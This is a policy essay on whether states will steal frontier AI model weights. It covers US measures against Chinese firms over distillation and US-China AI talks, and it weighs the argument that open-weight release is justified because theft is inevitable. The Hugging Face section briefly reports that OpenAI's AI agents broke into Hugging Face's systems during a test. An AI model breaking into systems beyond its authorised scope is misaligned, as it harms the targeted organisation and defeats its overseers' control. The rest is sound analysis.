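An American interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. But *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, American officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended the technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026). That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

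Since the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese firms by name on 8 September, the US government has taken several steps against Chinese AI companies.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Sanctions on Ding's start-up, its alleged investor MiraclePlus and three affiliates | Theft of Google's trade secrets |
| 20 October | An order removing DeepSeek's products from federal civilian computer systems | Government data could reach servers in China |
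| 19 November | Licences for overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies | Preventing foreign use of American chips from threatening national security |

The reasons come from The Straits Times, Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). None of the three steps formally punishes distillation, although the companies may see them as punishment. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Ding's start-up. The November rule also removed a Biden-era export control on model weights, which officials had already said they would not enforce.

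China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory within a day, calling the accusations baseless and distillation a common practice, and pointing out that American companies distil Chinese models too. The ministry said China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. After the October measures, the ministry again promised to protect Chinese companies but announced no specific retaliation, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

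These threats matter because punishing China also hurts the United States. According to Just Security, Beijing's most serious reply would probably be restrictions on critical minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes. A source familiar with trade talks in July complained more generally of Chinese measures that seek to "deter lawful U.S. national security actions" (Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026)). The two countries also have a trade truce that lasts until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A Chinese official estimating *R* would have to consider both the sanctions Washington could impose and the chance that it would decide against them, as it did in June.

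Refusing access seems to have done more than threats. One person told Reuters that Z.AI missed its planned November release of its flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The article also reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot has denied that its latest model's gains came from distillation (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

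Better safeguards against distillation reduce *N* in the inequality. If they lower the safer route's value in the example from 15 to 7, theft, worth 8, becomes the better choice.

### The US–China talks leave theft out

In July, protecting intellectual property was supposed to be near the top of the agenda for the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi, according to Asia Times, but the published results barely mention it. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Before the summit, Bessent had said the channel would be for national security incidents, and America's trade representative said export controls were not on the AI agenda (The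 Business Times, *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*).

Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that in November Bessent described the dialogue's subjects as shared risks, testing models before release, keeping people in control and warning each other of serious incidents. Its account does not list theft among them. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

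So there is no public promise about stealing weights, even one as limited as that of 2015. The guardrails might eventually include one. An American official could also use the incident channel to complain about a theft, but the other side wouldn't have to do anything about it.

China may have a growing reason to want such a promise, because a country that keeps valuable weights to itself could lose them if stealing weights becomes normal. In October, China proposed export controls on advanced AI, including the weights and source code of its most capable models, citing the risk of misuse (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*). Open-source technology would be exempt.

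### Would a decisive technology override these fears?

Some scholars think states are more cautious in cyberspace than their abilities would suggest. *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had engaged in cyber conflict, and that most incidents were limited. Valeriano and Maness attribute this to restraint, since a serious attack could escalate or come back to harm the attacker. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Joseph Nye, 2017) adds that even when nobody threatens to retaliate, states may hold back because their economies depend on each other or because breaking a norm would damage their reputation.

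This research is mainly about attacks that disrupt or destroy. Copying a file breaks nothing, which is why states tolerate so much spying. Valeriano and Maness also had to rely on publicly known incidents, which leave out the quietest operations. Fear of escalation is more likely to stop a state from bombing a data centre than from copying a model stored there.

Others expect AI to become so important that a state would accept almost any penalty. Mahmood warns that AI's geopolitical importance could draw "even more egregious practices" from China, and wants Washington to go on the offensive to deter them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), treat espionage as the first tactic a state would use to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its spies would learn about the rival's projects so that it could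 choose what to sabotage. The purpose of this spying is to find targets, not to copy weights, but they clearly don't expect fear of escalation to prevent it.

The theft of the atomic bomb's design supports the view that political costs don't restrain a state that could steal. The Soviet Union stole the design from the United States during the Second World War, when the two were allies and American supplies were helping to keep the Red Army fighting. The Soviets had a great deal to lose if the Americans found out.

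Under this inequality, theft of a decisive technology is much harder to deter. If *V* is 1,000 instead of 100 and nothing else changes, the attempt is worth 278, and the penalty would have to exceed 566, 14 times the original, to make the safer route, worth 15, the better choice. But the other numbers would probably change too. A government that thought a model could decide the balance of power would guard it more closely and might respond to its theft with sabotage or force, not just sanctions. The thief would also have to believe that the model was decisive before stealing it, and Lohn's account of China's aims suggests that its leaders had not reached that conclusion by the spring of 2026.

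## The argument that weights should be released because they will be stolen

Some people who expect states to steal frontier weights think developers may as well publish them. They argue that a determined rival can get the model anyway, so secrecy mostly denies access to everyone else.

### What Zuckerberg and Andreessen said

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made this argument in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. At the time, Meta published the weights of its Llama models, while OpenAI and Google kept their best ones private. Zuckerberg wrote that closing models to keep them from China, as some people wanted, "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies" (quoted in Maginative's *The Illusion of Open Source AI*). He argued that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively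 easy", and that most technology companies do far too little to make it harder. If every developer closed its models, he expected a few big companies and America's adversaries to have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out.

He was roughly right about the size. At one byte per weight, a model with 800 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes, and some thumb drives hold a terabyte. But storing the file is the easy part of stealing it. His remark about technology companies describes their habits in 2024, so it supports the conditional claim better than the strong one.

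Marc Andreessen's best-known statement on the subject was partly a joke. In March 2024, Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was arguing online with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen called American AI companies the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and wrote that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized". He then explained that he didn't want the government to intervene and was mainly pointing out the folly of closed development (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*). He seems to have meant that if AGI were really as dangerous as the atomic bomb, nobody would leave it with a company that spies can easily rob.

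One can also conclude that the company should improve its security. Aschenbrenner drew that conclusion in *Lock Down the Labs*, where he complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of important defence projects. War on the Rocks (2025) repeated the Swiss cheese line when it warned that espionage could help Beijing gain a "strategic monopoly on global power". Weak security supports publishing the weights only if nobody can fix it, or if fixing it isn't worthwhile.

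Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, thinks nobody can keep AI secrets. According to *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a16z's summary of his views, Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion", and closed models only restricted American innovation. This is poor evidence about weights, because they are much harder to steal than methods, and being a Chinese national doesn't make an employee a spy. a16z also has a financial interest in open models, because it invests in AI start-ups that can save money by using free ones.

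### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Adversary states will get the weights whatever the developer does.
2. Keeping the weights closed therefore denies them only to allies, small firms and researchers.
3. So publishing the weights costs little and gains much.

Step 1 is the strong claim, but the history of state theft supports the conditional claim much better. If developers could greatly reduce the chance of theft, Zuckerberg's complaint about careless companies would be at least as good a reason for them to improve their security as to publish their models.

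Step 2 leaves out many of the people secrecy keeps from getting the weights, including criminals, terrorists and most governments. A company near SL3 may have little hope of stopping China's best hackers but still keep its model from thousands of less capable people who would misuse it.

Step 2 also exaggerates what allies, small firms and researchers lose. Most of them can pay to use a closed model, although they can't study its weights, change it freely or run it in private. A government that wants its allies to have a model could arrange to share the weights only with them.

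The same reasoning would require a developer to publish much more than its weights. Maginative objects that Meta kept Llama's training data secret, which suggests that Meta saw an advantage in secrecy. If spies can take whatever they like, hiding the data was pointless too. Methods leak more easily than weights, so the argument gives a developer even more reason to publish its methods.

### How publication differs from theft

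A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself, because sharing it would give away the state's advantage and could reveal the theft. Publishing the weights gives the model to every other state and to any criminal with enough computers.

Nevo said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that once you have the weights, you can "pretty much do whatever you want". Publishing the weights gives that freedom to everyone, rather than only to the one spy agency that steals them.

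A stolen copy may spread further, as the NSA's hacking tools did, and a state might leak a rival's model to hurt the company that made it. Publishing the weights would turn that risk of wider spread into a certainty.

Theft also takes time and may fail. If it takes a year, the developer has a year to build better models and help others prepare for what this one can do. If the developer discovers the theft, it can warn the organisations the thief is likely to attack. Publication is immediate and irreversible. A developer that keeps its weights closed this year can still publish them next year, so waiting has value when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is.

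In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Zuckerberg writes about biological weapons, saying that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble. If harmful cases start to appear, he thinks "we should adjust our strategy". That would work for a closed model, because the company could tighten its filters the same day. If the company had published the weights, it could only withhold the next model, and people could go on misusing the old one.

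### How much harm publication adds

Let *p* be the chance of theft, *S* the harm if one state has the model and *E* the harm if everyone has it. Closed weights cause an expected harm of *p*·*S*, and published ones cause *E*, so publication adds:

*E* − *p*·*S*

Suppose *S* is 50, *E* is 80 and the chance of theft is 60%. Keeping the weights closed leads to an expected harm of 30, and publishing them adds 50. If theft is certain, publishing still adds 30, because criminals and other states get the model too. The table also covers cases where the theft happens late or the stolen copy spreads. It assumes harm builds up evenly over the time the model matters.

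| What happens if the weights stay closed | Expected harm | Harm that publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 80 |
| 60% chance of an immediate theft | 30 | 50 |
| Certain theft, immediately | 50 | 30 |
| Certain theft, halfway through the time the model matters | 25 | 55 |
| Certain theft, immediately, with a 20% chance that the copy spreads to everyone at once | 56 | 24 |

Publishing is worthwhile if its benefits exceed the figure in the last column. If any theft would happen immediately, the chance of theft affects the decision only when the benefits are between 30 and 80. Benefits above 80 justify publishing even if theft is impossible, and benefits below 30 don't justify it even if theft is certain. If the benefits are worth 40, for example, publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above 80%.

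The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But as long as a model does more harm when everyone has it than when one state does, proving that theft is inevitable doesn't show that publishing the weights would do no further harm.

### What if one state's monopoly is worse?

Defenders of openness can reply that a model may do less harm when everyone has it. Zuckerberg asks his readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but he thinks that if everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the same skills, they could repair their own systems.

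If he is right, *E* could be lower than *S*. Suppose *E* is 40 and *S* is still 50. Publication then raises the expected harm by 10 if the chance of theft is 60%, but lowers it by 10 if theft is certain. This is the best version of the argument from theft, because theft creates the monopoly that publication would break. It also fits Zuckerberg's 2024 prediction that closed models would end up with a few big companies and America's adversaries.

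The reply works better for hacking than for biological weapons. A software company can send a fix for a flaw to millions of computers, but nobody can do that for people's bodies. Zuckerberg proposes controlling the physical materials and developing cures faster, but both would take time.

Even with hacking, it matters who gets the model first. Hospitals and water companies can be slow to update their software, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. Zuckerberg partly accepts this in his essay. He wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. This would give defenders a useful head start, but it would also put more copies of unreleased weights outside the developer, where a state might find them easier to steal.

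### Hugging Face and the need for a model of one's own

OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test that went wrong. While dealing with the breach in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model, champions open-weight push* (2026). Defenders often need to ask a model the same questions as attackers, and a filter can't always tell who is asking. The case is a good example for supporters of openness, and Zuckerberg cites it in his essay.

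The case is good evidence that some defenders need a model whose restrictions they control, but weaker evidence that developers should publish their best models. Hugging Face managed with a model that was already free, and developers of closed models could solve much of the problem by lifting the filters for organisations they have checked. But an organisation under attack may not have time to apply for special access, and it may not want to send details of its weaknesses to another company. GLM-5.2 was also equally available to attackers.

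None of this depends on whether a state can steal weights, because Hugging Face would have needed the same help even if every closed model were perfectly secure.

### When free models are already close

Publication adds little harm if people can already download something almost as good. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, and Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, thinks no leading developer is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If a free model already made possible 90% of the harm in the example, publishing a slightly better model with a 60% chance of being stolen would add 5 to the harm instead of 50.

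However, most of the benefits shrink too. People who already have a free model gain only the improvement over it, so a developer can't weigh the full benefit of openness against the reduced harm. Some benefits don't shrink. A business that distrusts Chinese models might value an American one that is no more capable, and Zuckerberg wants widely used models to reflect American values.

Averages can also hide the most important gaps. A new model might be four months ahead in general but much further ahead in finding software flaws. In that case, the fact that good free models exist for writing essays or code is weak evidence that publishing the new one is safe.

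### What Meta has done since

Meta has become more selective since the 2024 letter. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model, which *Life After Llama* describes as a significant loss for developers who had built projects on Llama. Meta began publishing weights again that August.

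| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights at release |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights and can run on a laptop. Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* reports that Meta made it by distilling Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open, the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, has 816 billion weights, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 for ten weeks before publishing its weights. Three days before that release, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, available through its API and its coding product.

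Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder Full at 56, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and above GPT-6 Astra at 53, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. A model this close to the best would be one of the first a state would want to steal. If closing models "will not work", Meta has no security reason to keep Muse Wonder Full closed.

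Meta has commercial reasons to withhold Muse Wonder's weights. It now charges developers the same price for the model as Claude Opus 5.5, and publishing the weights would let others run it without paying Meta. Commercial concerns also seem to have influenced Meta's earlier decisions. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the company's move away from open models to the poor reception of Llama 4. Patience's analyst report *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) interprets the return to open models as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that the company doesn't control.

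Meta also checks whether a model is too dangerous to publish. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training for the open version and reports that the model met the company's thresholds for release. Skilled users can undo such training, so the decision to publish matters more than the training does. That decision is mostly Meta's, because the Trump administration reportedly told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

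These thresholds make sense only if keeping a dangerous model closed does some good. They don't prove that Zuckerberg has changed his mind about espionage, since a company can think theft likely and still want to keep a model from criminals, whom his 2024 argument left out.

His August essay doesn't mention espionage. It supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign developers, and describes even a two-month lead over competitors as "incredibly valuable". If a two-month lead is that valuable, so is a defence that delays theft by only two months. Publishing a model on the day it is ready would give up that time.

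### Reasons to publish that don't depend on theft

Most of the reasons for publishing weights would remain even if a developer could guarantee that nobody would ever steal them. Businesses would still want cheap models they can adapt and use without sending their data to another company, although CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that running such models at scale can take a lot of computing power and expertise. Researchers would still want to study the weights. American developers would still face competition from Chinese open-weight models, which Horowitz fears will spread Beijing's values around the world.

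Perfect security would increase the worry about concentrated power, because a few companies would then have complete control of the best models. In his essay, Zuckerberg says the most dangerous course is for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Someone who agrees with him could support releasing weights without believing that any state will steal them.

These reasons may be enough to justify publishing a particular model. A supporter who also claims that theft is inevitable must defend a claim that is much harder to prove, and may encourage developers to neglect the security of models they don't intend to publish.

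The argument from theft is also hard to combine with the argument that free models are already close to the frontier. A model far ahead of the free ones is the most tempting to steal, but publishing it would add the most harm. Publishing a model that free ones have nearly matched may be fairly safe, but that is because people can already get something similar, and the chance that a state would have stolen it has little to do with it.
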